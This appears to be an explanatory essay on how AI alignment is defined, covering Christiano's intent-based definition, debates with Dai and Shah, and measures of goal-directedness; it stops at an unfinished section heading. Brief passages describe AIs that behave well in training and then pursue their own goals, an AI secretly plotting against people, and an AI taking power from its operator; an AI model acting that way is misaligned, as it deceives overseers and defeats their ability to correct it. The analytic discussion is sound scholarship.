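# Competing definitions of AI alignment: intent, relation to humans, and internal goals

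## What a definition of AI alignment has to settle

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act on the aims, or for the good, of the people they serve. The term also refers to the research field that works on this problem. It appears in machine-learning papers and in the European Union's AI Act, which uses the phrase "alignment with human intent", but people who use it do not agree on what it means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, collect some of the definitions that researchers give in passing. One is that an aligned system acts in accordance with human values. Another is that it has the goals and values its designers intended. A third is that the developers of an application can tune the system to the norms of the community that uses it. If that community has ugly norms, a chatbot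 could easily meet the third definition and fail the first.

### Bearer, target and match

Jha and colleagues start from the grammar of the word "aligned", which says that one thing agrees with another. A mechanic who says that a car's wheels are aligned means aligned with each other and with the frame, but doesn't have to say so because other mechanics already know. The phrase "aligned AI" also leaves something out, but people fill in the missing part differently. A definition therefore has to say what is aligned (the bearer) and what it is aligned with (the target).

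The bearer might be a model's visible behaviour, its motives, the goal it picked up in training, the objective its developers trained it on, or a whole group of systems working together. Disagreement about the bearer is easy to miss. For example, a recommender system could maximise clicks, as its designers intended, while its users grow more polarised. Someone who treats the software as the bearer and the designers' intentions as the target will find nothing wrong, while someone who judges the software and its users together against a standard such as social cohesion will call the system misaligned, even if the two agree on every fact about the case. Jha and colleagues argue that people in disputes over alignment often disagree about what they want to align, as well as the standard it should meet.

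The target of alignment can be instructions, intentions, preferences, values, or idealised versions of any of these. These can differ even in ordinary life. For example, a passenger tells a taxi driver to hurry to the station because he wants to catch a train, but the driver knows that the train is not running today. Driving to the station follows the passenger's instruction but does not serve his intention.

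A definition that names the bearer and target of alignment must also say what it means for them to match. Suppose a family goes abroad for the summer and leaves its garden to a gardener. A clumsy gardener tries hard to carry out the family's wishes but drowns the cacti. A lazy gardener does nothing, but the rain falls at the right intervals and the family comes home to a garden in perfect order. A devoted gardener loves the garden just as the family does, so much that he refuses to cut down the old pear tree when they phone to say it must go. The family is the principal, meaning the person or group on whose behalf someone else, or an AI system, acts. If alignment means trying to do what the principal wants, the clumsy gardener is aligned. If it means producing good results, the lazy one is, and if it means sharing a goal, the devoted one has the best claim. Researchers use the word "alignment"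 for all three.

### Three kinds of definition

*Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of alignment methods, reports that the field has no consensus on a definition and sets out several. One is based on intent. The researcher Paul Christiano calls a system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Another is based on the system's relationship with humans. For this, the survey cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on "friendly AI" and "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the wishes humanity would agree on if people knew more and had thought longer. The definition the survey adopts is based on objectives. It requires both the outer objectives, which designers set, and the inner objectives, which the system ends up optimising, to align with human values.

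They also mention a fourth approach, listing the problems that alignment researchers work on, such as avoiding harmful side effects, withstanding adversaries, exploring safely and learning values. Such a list helps in deciding whether a paper belongs in the field, but not whether a particular system is aligned, so it isn't part of the comparison.

The sorting belongs to the survey. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky divided the field this way, and the fit is a little awkward. Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a goal to give to an AI, a decade before MIRI called its problem "alignment". The phrase "relationship with humans" does not really separate Yudkowsky from Christiano either, since the person whose wants matter in Christiano's definition is normally a human too. And Shen and colleagues describe their own definition as an "intrinsic" one, a label they seem to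 apply to Christiano's as well. The division is still worth keeping, because the three kinds of definition give different answers about bearer, target and match:

| Kind of definition | Bearer | Target | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| By intent | The system's motives | What its principal wants | Trying |
| By relation to humans | The system's conduct, or the goal its builders give it | Human benefit, or what humans would want on reflection | Good results, or a shared goal |
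| By outer and inner objectives | The training objective and the learned goal | Human values | A shared goal, at two separate points |

### How the word came into use

People worried about AI alignment long before they called it that. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* that people who use machines too fast to interrupt must make sure beforehand that the aim they build in is the one they truly want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute used the name "Friendly AI" for the study of how to make advanced systems benefit humans and not harm them. A 2002 paper by Shapiro and Shachter was about "value alignment", but few people cited it.

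The term caught on after November 2014, when Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, published *Of myths and moonshine*, a short essay for the website Edge. In it, he urged the field to build intelligence "provably aligned with human values" and named the "value alignment problem" (Russell, 2014). In a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford reprinted, he compared the danger to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, Russell reads Wiener's warning as a description of the same failure.

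MIRI switched from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" in those same weeks. Its drafts still used the old term on 23 October 2014 and used the new one by 20 November, according to MIRI's Rob Bensinger in the discussion thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*. Bensinger explains that MIRI left out the word "value" so that people would not think teaching a machine values was the whole problem. It is unclear who coined the name. Bensinger remembers Russell suggesting it to MIRI, but another commenter says they asked Russell in person and he denied it.

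The word then spread quickly. According to a timeline by the researcher davidad in the thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015 and Christiano used it in 2016. Christiano later renamed a blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment", and the Alignment Newsletter and the Alignment Forum started in 2018. The word's meaning was already changing. MIRI's research agenda of late 2014 called a system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. Less than two years later, MIRI's agenda of July 2016 used the word for a different target, alignment with the interests of the system's operators.

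### Circular definitions

Definitions of alignment are often criticized as circular or vague. Circularity and vagueness each take several forms, some of them harmless.

A definition of alignment is harmfully circular if only someone who already knows which systems are aligned can apply it. In the simplest case, the definition repeats the term it defines, as in "a fair price is a price that is fair". A circle can also run through several statements. Suppose a reputable antique dealer is one that belongs to the guild, and the guild admits all and only reputable dealers. Each statement sounds informative, but together they teach nothing to a customer who cannot already pick out reputable dealers. A definition of AI alignment would be circular in the same way if it said that an aligned system has good goals, that good goals are the ones good training produces, and that good training is training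 that yields aligned systems.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), by Anil Gupta and Stephen Mackereth, gives the usual standard for catching such cases. On the traditional account, a definition must make the defined term eliminable, meaning that for every sentence containing the term, it supplies an equivalent sentence without it. Whether a definition does this depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Explaining "aligned" by "good" makes progress if "good" already has a meaning of its own, but it is circular if the only account anyone can give of good conduct in an AI is that it is the conduct of an aligned AI.

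Repeating the defined word does not by itself make a definition circular. The definition that Shen and colleagues adopt explains alignment as objectives that "align with human values", but "align" has its ordinary meaning there and could be replaced by "match". (What the objectives have to match is a separate difficulty.) Mathematicians often write definitions that look circular. They define powers of a number by two rules, $m^0 = 1$ and $m^{n+1} = m^n \cdot m$, so the second rule defines one power in terms of another. Working out $2^3$ requires $2^2$, which requires $2^1$, which requires $2^0$, which the first rule gives directly. The exponent falls by one at each step, so the calculation ends. "Ancestor" can be defined the same way, as a parent or a parent of an ancestor.

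In a harder kind of self-reference, no first rule ends the regress, but the definition may still give some results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on definitions illustrates this with an invented predicate, G. A thing is G if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and Plato is G, or if it is Aristotle and Aristotle is not G. One applies the definition to any initial guess about which things are G, then to each result in turn. If the guess is that everything is G, the first result is Socrates and Plato, the second adds Aristotle, and the third removes him again. If the guess is that only Xenocrates is G, the results alternate between Socrates with Aristotle and Socrates alone.

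Socrates comes out as G whatever the opening guess, and Xenocrates never does. Those results are as firm as any from an ordinary definition. Plato's status also settles, but it depends on the opening guess, while Aristotle's keeps flipping forever. Fashion is somewhat like Plato's case, because if fashionable clothes are the clothes that fashionable people wear, a good deal depends on who was fashionable last year. Definitions of alignment can be circular in this way when the target is what people want and the AI system helps shape what they want. Such a definition should be judged by which cases it settles the same way from every starting point, rather than rejected just for being circular.

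### Vague and unfinished definitions

"Vague" is used just as loosely. In the strict sense, a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*. A man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again will not help. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of vehicles. A car is clearly a vehicle, but people disagree about whether an elevator is, and the same person may answer differently on different occasions. The same problem could arise with an AI model that does what its user wants in 97 conversations out of 100 and pursues something else in the other three. Someone could have the full transcripts and a perfect account of the model's workings and still not know whether to say that it is trying to do what its user wants.

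A second problem is that a definition can be underspecified, which means it can't be applied to any case until someone fills a gap in it. For example, "Is she tall?" has no answer until somebody says whether she is being compared with jockeys or with basketball players. This differs from vagueness, which leaves only borderline cases unsettled. Alignment definitions often have such gaps, and their writers sometimes acknowledge them. Yudkowsky's Arbital page *AI alignment* describes the research topic as how to develop advanced machines so that running them produces "good outcomes in the real world", and adds that "good" is a placeholder for ideas still under debate. Shen and colleagues admit that their definition is somewhat imprecise because it does not say what human values are. Elsewhere in the survey, they ask whether a training objective should answer to all cultures or only to some,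 so whose values count is also unspecified. Filling a gap can still leave borderline cases, since some people are borderline tall for a jockey.

Sometimes a definition of alignment gives a definite answer, but nobody can find out what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness distinguishes absolute borderline cases, where the question itself is incomplete, from relative ones, where the question is complete but our means of answering it are inadequate. For example, detectives were once unable to tell which of two identical twins had committed a murder, even though there was a fact of the matter. Once they learned that twins have different fingerprints, they could settle some of those cases. Whether a neural network has learned one goal or another that looks just like it in training may also be a relative borderline case. If so, the problem is that our instruments are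 inadequate, not that the definition is vague, but a company deciding whether to release a model still cannot do much with an answer it cannot obtain.

It helps to keep these problems separate because they need different remedies. Better measurement may reveal whether a system meets a definition when that is hidden, but it cannot settle whose values count, which takes a moral or political choice. Genuine borderline cases can be settled only by stipulating where the line falls and acknowledging that it is a stipulation.

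Ambiguity is a different problem from borderline cases. An engineer who calls a model aligned should qualify the claim on learning that the model is a borderline case in the engineer's own sense of the word, but has no reason to retract it just because a colleague uses the word in another sense. Many apparent disagreements about whether a system is aligned turn out to involve two senses of the word.

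### A test to carry forward

A useful test of any definition is whether we can use it to judge if a system is aligned from facts stated without the word "aligned" or a synonym. This is the eliminability standard in practical form. The facts may concern what the system did, what its training rewarded, what is going on inside it, or what some person wants. "Friendly", "safe" and "beneficial" count as synonyms only if they can't be explained without relying on "aligned". If a definition fails the test, it helps to ask whether it is circular or leaves something unspecified, because only the second problem can be fixed by deciding what to fill in.

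A definition can pass the test and still be useless, as "a system is aligned if it never sends an email" does. Most of the serious proposals are what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explications, which keep some central uses of a word and stipulate the rest for a purpose. Because an explication is partly stipulated, it is a weak objection that some people use the word differently. A stronger objection is that the definition counts a system as aligned when its own author would be afraid to switch it on.

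## Alignment as intent: what Christiano's definition says and leaves out

The definition of alignment by intent comes from Christiano's blog post *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). Christiano wrote that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what ...". Solving the alignment problem then means finding out how to give powerful AI this property. He warned that others used the term much more broadly. His definition covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing, but not working out what the right thing is. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), he used the more specific name "intent alignment" for the same definition.

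### A claim about motives

Christiano's model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. An AI in the same relation to H would be aligned with H, regardless of its knowledge or ability. An assistant who learns everything there is to know about H becomes a better assistant, but no more aligned. The definition therefore counts the clumsy gardener as aligned, but not the lazy one.

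The definition also leaves out why A is trying to do what H wants. One gardener may work hard for the wage and another because he is fond of the family, but they are equally aligned today because both are trying to do what the family wants. They will behave differently once the wages stop, so the difference in motive matters to anyone planning to rely on them for years.

A system needs some minimum ability before it makes sense to ask whether it is aligned with H. Christiano doubts that the question means anything if the system cannot recognise H or communicate with H. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who defended the definition in the comments on the post, gave the example of a program that reads handwritten digits. The program is useful, but it would be odd to ask whether it is trying to help.

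Alignment in this sense is always alignment with someone. An assistant who does everything possible for a burglar is aligned with the burglar and not with the householder. Calling a system "aligned" without saying with whom leaves H unspecified. Christiano sometimes does this himself. In the interview with Filan, he begins with an AI that does what "you" want, moves within a few sentences to what "we" want, and then illustrates misalignment with a system working at cross purposes to humanity. This shift is harmless when one person has one assistant, but it matters more when one company trains a model, another deploys it and a member of the public talks to it.

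### Apples and oranges

"Trying to do what H wants" has two readings, and Christiano explicitly chose between them. Philosophers call them *de dicto* (roughly "about what is said") and *de re* (roughly "about the thing"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* explains the difference with W. V. Quine's example "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". This can mean that Ralph thinks there are spies, which is the de dicto reading, or that there is a particular person whom Ralph takes for a spy, which is the de re reading.

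In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano intends his definition to be read de dicto, so he calls A aligned, because A is trying to do whatever H wants and apples are its best guess. On a de re reading, A is not trying to do what H wants, because H wants oranges and A isn't trying to get any.

In the reverse case, an assistant wants to give everyone oranges, whether or not they want them, and H happens to want oranges. This assistant satisfies the de re reading because it is trying to do the very thing H wants done. It doesn't satisfy the de dicto reading, because H's wishes play no part in its motivation. The two assistants respond differently when H corrects them. The one that bought apples goes back to the store when it learns that H wants oranges, while the other keeps bringing oranges even after it learns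 that H no longer wants them.

This is a good reason to prefer the de dicto reading. It picks out the assistant who will change course on learning what H wants, and AI developers don't expect to tell an AI everything in advance. Christiano granted that the de re reading would also be defensible, but he liked it less because it brings in every problem of finding out what H wants, and he thought those problems were less urgent.

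### When to ask

The apple-buyer could have asked H. On Christiano's account, an aligned AI also tries to do what H wants when deciding whether to clarify H's preferences. Whether it should ask depends on how much the matter is worth to H, how confident the AI already is, and how annoying the question would be.

A small calculation shows how these weigh against each other. The numbers are made up for illustration. Let the right fruit be worth 10 to H and the wrong fruit 2, and let a question cost H 1 in annoyance. If A's guess is right with probability $p$, buying on the guess is worth on average

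$$10p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 8p.$$

Asking guarantees the right fruit, but the question reduces the value to H by 1, so asking is worth $10 - 1 = 9$. Buying is worth 8.4 at 80% confidence, so A should ask, but 9.6 at 95%, so A should buy. The two options are equal when A's confidence $p$ satisfies $2 + 8p = 9$, which is at 87.5%. A should ask whenever the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the loss from asking. Here the wrong fruit means a loss of only 8 for H. If the loss were 100, A should ask unless it was at least 99% sure.

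A may get these numbers wrong. Suppose A is 80% sure about the apples but believes that H hates interruptions, and so counts a question as a loss of 3. A then values asking at 7 and buys without asking, which on average leaves H worse off by 0.6 than if A had asked. A is still aligned under Christiano's definition, which allows for errors at this level too. He mentions an AI that stays quiet when it should have spoken because it doesn't understand when it may interrupt.

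Suppose a second assistant skips the question because the store pays a commission on apples. This assistant is not aligned, even though the two shopping trips look the same to an observer. Whether an assistant is aligned under this definition depends on intent, which a single piece of behaviour may not reveal.

### What an aligned system can get wrong

Under Christiano's definition, an aligned system can still make many kinds of mistakes. It may misunderstand an instruction or be wrong about what H wants at the moment. It may fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that H would mind. It may make moral and psychological mistakes. Christiano says it may even try to build another aligned AI and accidentally build an unaligned one. That successor could do all the damage that people fear from unaligned AI, and the system that built it would still count as aligned.

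In an exchange with Rob Bensinger of MIRI, Christiano listed several ways a well-meaning AI might go badly wrong that he would not call alignment problems. In one, somebody threatens to blow up the world and the AI gives in, although its operators would on reflection have wanted it to refuse. In another, the AI accepts a risk of extinction that they would have found far too high. In a third, pressure from competitors leads an AI that doesn't understand consciousness to gamble on running simulations, which turn out to contain a catastrophic amount of suffering. Christiano argued that people will face these questions whether or not they build AI, and that the techniques for answering them probably have little in common with the techniques for building an AI that won't kill its makers outright. But if an AI took control of the world away from people and then could never resolve such questions,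 he thought that would probably be an alignment failure.

Christiano also accepted that an aligned AI could kill everyone by mistake, and thought that any sensible definition would allow this. A definition can require more than good intentions without requiring omniscience, though he is right that only omniscience would rule out every fatal mistake. Bensinger wanted "aligned" to imply that a system fails gracefully when its developers have overlooked something, and that their moral errors do not automatically end in catastrophe. Another participant in the discussion had classed all of Christiano's cases as alignment failures, and said they were exactly the mistakes to fear from a well-intentioned assistant whose mind worked differently from most people's.

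Under Christiano's definition, an aligned AI can act in alarming ways without making a mistake. He imagined an AI that is given an indirect description of his long-term values and pursues them effectively. It would probably take power away from him in the short term, to expand faster and keep him safer. He called this AI aligned but not "corrigible", a term for systems that leave their operators able to correct them or shut them down. Readers who assume that "aligned" means safe will be badly misled by his usage.

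### Why draw the line so tightly

Christiano kept the scope narrow because he thought the problems a broader definition would add are much less urgent and would probably take quite different techniques to solve. He didn't insist on the word "alignment", but he thought there had to be some term to distinguish this problem from others such as "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy".

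In the comments, Christiano added that broad definitions have no natural limit. If alignment means that running an AI leads to good long-term outcomes, then research into exotic physics counts as alignment research, because an AI that knew more physics would be less likely to destroy the world in an experiment. Making an AI better at prediction would also count. Christiano rejected any definition that doesn't distinguish alignment from general capability.

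The narrow scope also leaves out some safety measures. Christiano had earlier called his subject "the control problem", after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The control problem is how to cope with an AI whose preferences might differ from its operator's, and one way is to lock the AI in a very secure box. Alignment in Christiano's sense means preventing that difference, so even a perfect box would control a hostile AI without aligning it.

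### Motivation and competence

Shah gave the fullest defence of dividing the problem this way. He wrote that the usual approach was to define the behaviour one wants from an AI and then work out how to obtain it. Christiano's definition suggests instead first building a system that is trying to do what we want (motivation), then making it good enough to succeed (competence).

Shah's main argument was about how each approach fails. A powerful system that pursues a slightly wrong definition can produce terrible results. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A system that is trying to help but lacks skill will mostly make small mistakes. Shah hoped that even slightly faulty motives might do limited harm, because a system that is nearly right may tend to move closer to what its operators want. He also pointed out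 that people manage the motivation part all the time: he could imagine a person who sincerely wanted to help him, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour for his goals. The split also leaves room for a system and its operator to talk to each other, which is awkward to fit into the older approach.

Shah conceded that the new framework had drawbacks. Motivation and competence are informal notions, while the older approach can use the mathematics of expected utility, in which an agent picks the action with the best average outcome by its own scale of value. Researchers had also done little work in the new framework. Many of them would say that any sufficiently intelligent system ends up acting like an expected utility maximiser, which would bring back the old difficulties, but Shah did not find this convincing.

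The weakest part of the defence is the claim that incompetence leads to small problems. This is true of an assistant buying fruit, but the cases Christiano put to Bensinger are all failures of competence by his own classification, and some are as large as failures can be. Shah answered that a well-motivated system would see that it should take no drastic, irreversible step before it understood its operators better. This applies the rule from the fruit calculation to very high stakes, and it works as long as the system can tell which decisions have high stakes.

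The split between motivation and competence is also less clear than it looks. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, tested it with an AI made of two parts: a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help H, and an "oracle", a superintelligent system that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks a question that sets the oracle optimising for something harmful, which destroys the world. Shah at first called this a plain failure of competence, since the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw the result. Dai replied that once the oracle had started on its harmful course, the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what H wanted. Shah then said he had been thinking only of the imitation. He thought the combined system had no single motivation, but if he had to judge it, he would say it failed on motivation. Christiano answered that the combination is not aligned in situations where the imitation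 would ask such questions.

Whether the system counts as aligned therefore depends on whether one judges the imitation alone or the whole machine. By Christiano's answer, it also depends on the situation, so a system could be aligned in one situation and misaligned in another with no change to its design.

### Harm from well-meant help

Dai mainly objected to what the definition leaves out. Dai accepted the split between motivation and competence as a way to break a large problem into parts, but denied that all the urgent problems concern motivation. Calling only the motivation problems "alignment" suggests that the others can wait.

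Dai most wanted to keep attention on the risk that well-meaning AI systems will corrupt human values. Image classifiers often give absurd answers when shown inputs unlike their training data or inputs designed to fool them, and human values may be fragile in the same way. Helpful AIs could give people so much power, so fast, that their moral development can't keep up. They could invent pleasures that some parts of the mind cannot resist, like far stronger versions of today's video games and social media. While sincerely trying to be useful, they could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. In each case the AI is trying to do what H wants, but H ends up wanting something that would have horrified the earlier H.

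Shah expected a well-motivated AI to see that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai answered that nobody can say which actions are high-impact without already knowing a lot about what matters. For example, if only preventing suffering matters, and spreading through space would create a great deal of it, then a year spent on anything other than stopping space travel technology might be an irreversible loss. This caution works if the AI is slightly unsure about what H values, but if it is very unsure, almost any action might be irreversible. Shah was less optimistic about protecting people's values from deliberate manipulation by other AIs. He thought this protection would take a lot of competence, though he saw the problem as more distant.

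Christiano agreed that the corruption of values is a real problem, and he thought it deserved separate study and its own name. He based his case for putting alignment first on rough estimates rather than an argument of principle. In the comments he put the expected loss from misaligned AI at about 0.3% of the future's value for each year, and guessed that work on how values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective. Dai thought the two risks were of similar size, and noted that about twenty people then worked full-time on motivation and, as far as Dai knew, none on the corruption of values, so even a tenfold difference in risk would justify a couple of researchers. Christiano was happy with a ratio of about ten to one.

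Christiano conceded a point about the definition itself. He wrote that it is bad to use "a definitional move" to raise or lower the priority of research without saying so, and he thought he should not have written that he preferred his definition because the other problems were less urgent. Elsewhere in the thread, he considered softening the post but decided that its wording basically reflected what he meant, and the sentence about urgency is still in the post.

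Christiano had not dismissed the worry, though. When Filan asked him in 2021 about dangers from AI other than misalignment, he said he was most scared of where humanity's thinking about its own goals might end up once machines do much of the thinking. A society that takes a bad path will be content with where it ends up, and nobody outside it will be there to say it should try again. This is very close to Dai's problem, but Christiano still does not count it as part of "alignment".

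Much of the quarrel was therefore over labels, and Christiano and Dai nearly settled it. Christiano suggested "beneficial AI" for the broad field and "alignment" for the narrow problem. Dai thought this was the best choice on the merits, if everyone would adopt it. Agreeing on these terms would not have resolved the disagreement about how dangerous well-meant help could be, but it would have let people discuss it without first arguing over what "alignment" meant.

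### How wrong can a system be and still be trying?

Dai's other objection was about what the definition covers. It arose in the discussion under Dai's earlier post, *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, and Christiano wrote his clarification partly in response.

The test case was "mindcrime", Bostrom's word for harm that an AI does just by thinking. Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains that the most accurate way to predict a person's behavior may be to run a model of that person, and that a sufficiently detailed model might itself be conscious. An AI that considers many possibilities for each human could create and delete enormous numbers of such minds, some of them suffering, during an ordinary task.

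Dai imagined an AI that uses a hand-written procedure to work out what its user wants and then pursues it. The procedure generally works well, but it misses the fact that the user is appalled by mindcrime. Christiano said that this AI is trying to do what the user wants but has made a moral error, as the apple-buyer made an error about fruit. He contrasted it with a weak AI that secretly plots to kill everyone. That AI hides its plot because it knows that people would object, so it is not aligned.

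Dai replied that errors about H's values vary in kind and severity, and that some must be so bad that nobody would still say the AI was trying to do what H wants. The definition doesn't specify which errors those are. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, later raised the same difficulty about inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers what people want from how they behave. A system that starts from bad assumptions about human behaviour may infer something entirely wrong and pursue that. Kosoy asked where the line is between being wrong about what the user wants and optimising something unrelated. Shah answered that the system as described was not aligned, though he could see the fuzziness.

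This is hard to reconcile with the apple example, where the apple-buyer also drew a wrong conclusion about H and acted on it. The most promising difference is that the apple-buyer would accept H's correction, while a system with faulty assumptions built in might treat H's objection as further evidence for its mistake. This suggests a rule that a system can make errors and still be trying to do what H wants, as long as it would drop those errors when told about them. The rule works fairly well for Kosoy's case, but it is less useful for mindcrime, where the harm may be complete before anyone knows to object.

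In a comment on the Arbital page about mindcrime, Christiano suggested that an AI can ask about doubtful cases or avoid them, as long as this isn't too great a burden. He thought even a crude understanding of its operator's views would be enough to avoid the worst offences. Yudkowsky objected that the AI might not be able to learn which thoughts are crimes without thinking some of them. In terms of the fruit calculation, A can weigh guessing against asking only if the weighing itself does no harm, and with mindcrime it might. Christiano thought that an AI able to overpower humanity but unable to reason about such cases would be catastrophic for other reasons anyway.

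Dai also proposed making the definition exact by calling an AI "X% aligned" if, given unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano rejected this because an AI with unlimited computing power could do without the rough guesses about people that real systems have to make, so the measure would ignore the errors he and Dai were arguing about. He had no formal definition to offer instead. He said that anyone who talks about aligned or safe AI has to tolerate some mistakes, that nobody had convincingly explained which ones, and that there might be no sharp line between success and failure.

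In the post he wrote afterwards, Christiano called his definition "extremely imprecise". He expected it to correspond to some more exact concept, but thought that this might not become clear until researchers had made significant progress on the problem. He traced part of the imprecision to "trying", since it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. He considered "what H wants" even more problematic.

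## When an AI system can be said to be trying

Christiano's definition depends on the word "trying". Shen and colleagues call the definition too general because "almost all AI models are trying to do what their creators want". For example, the makers of a spam filter want it to catch spam, and it does. If this counts as trying, the filter is aligned with its makers, and so is nearly every other program that works.

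Christiano had already partly answered this in his post, where he said he thought it was a mistake to equate what a system is trying to do with the objective its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but a couple who are happy with one child are not trying to have as many descendants as possible. Similarly, developers may reward a model for answers that people rate highly, but the model may end up aiming at something else. Shen and colleagues accept this distinction elsewhere in their survey, where they warn of systems that behave well in training to keep people's trust and then pursue their own goals rather than their creators'.

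The reply shows that the training objective doesn't determine what a system is trying to do, but it leaves open what does. Shen and colleagues are right after all if the standard for trying is loose enough, but if it is too strict, no machine meets it and the definition applies to nothing.

### Trying as a useful prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a fairly loose standard. It holds that we are justified in saying a system has a goal if saying so helps us predict what the system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a numerical measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They start with a candidate goal and work out how an agent with that goal would behave at every level of competence, assuming as little else as possible. They then pick the level whose predictions best fit the system's behaviour, and measure how much better those predictions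 are than random guessing.

In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is an imperfect cheese-seeker that also succeeds 80% of the time. Scoring a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, this one scores on average

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50.$$

Random guessing scores $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

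This measure takes an agent's behaviour and a candidate goal, and gives a score rather than a yes or no. The score reflects how unlikely it is that the agent succeeded by accident, not how hard it was trying. When MacDermott and colleagues made a navigation task easier by enlarging the target area, agents that behaved perfectly got lower scores for pursuing the target. An assistant whose principal is easy to please would also score low, however devoted it was.

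MacDermott and colleagues note in a footnote that the measure treats avoiding something as equivalent to seeking it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for cheese. This is a worse problem for alignment, because a saboteur who reliably did the opposite of what H wants would score as high as a perfect assistant. They point out that giving a negative score to anything that does worse than chance could fix this.

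The score also depends on which outcomes one considers. If the choice of goals is flexible enough, any predictable system gets the top score for "wanting" to perform exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore tell us little. If such goals are allowed, every program counts as trying to do whatever it does, and the objection that the definition is too general succeeds.

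*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) asks whether a mouse going after cheese wants that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or just not to be hungry. The paper concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. The same difficulty arises for an assistant that fetches fruit. It may want H to be satisfied, to look satisfied, or to give it a good rating, and only the first is alignment in Christiano's sense. But the paper's conclusion seems too strong. We can often tell two such goals apart by testing the system where they would lead to different actions, for example by swapping the cheese for something else that fills the mouse up.

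### Trying as readiness to change course

Causal accounts of agency build on such experiments. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose a different price if its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

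A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold. Most systems trained by reward (reinforcement learning) also fail once their training is over, because they can no longer adapt. Kenton and colleagues do count a thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler. This may explain why Shen and colleagues' objection sounds plausible. A spam filter and its makers, taken together, are certainly trying to do what the makers want, but the makers are the ones trying.

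Language models are harder to classify. Their weights usually stay fixed while people use them, but they often change their behaviour when a user tells them that circumstances have changed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) makes use of this. It defines an agent as intending an outcome if some other action would have suited the agent just as well, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

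Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies only on behaviour, which tests whether the system acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. They applied it to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game where the player collects a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When experimenters put the coin right in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so they conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course, which by the same test means it had intended to get the coin. The first agent is a counterexample to the claim that models try to do what their creators want, although it doesn't show how common such cases are.

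The test also works for some conversations. A user told GPT-4 that they thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, it had intended to get the user medical help. We could also test the assistant who buys apples without asking, by saying that H already has whichever fruit H wanted. The assistant will still buy the apples if the aim was to earn the store's commission, but not if it was to please H.

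The test can also give strange results. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues consider two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case the harm was unintentional. Or it may already have known, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Such results are hard to interpret because a sentence meant to guarantee an outcome can also change what the model knows or cares about. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with an agent's own reasons if the agent responds optimally to every such change and switches actions only when it gains by doing so. They think GPT-4 comes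 close enough to meeting these conditions, but this is debatable.

### Three motives for one choice

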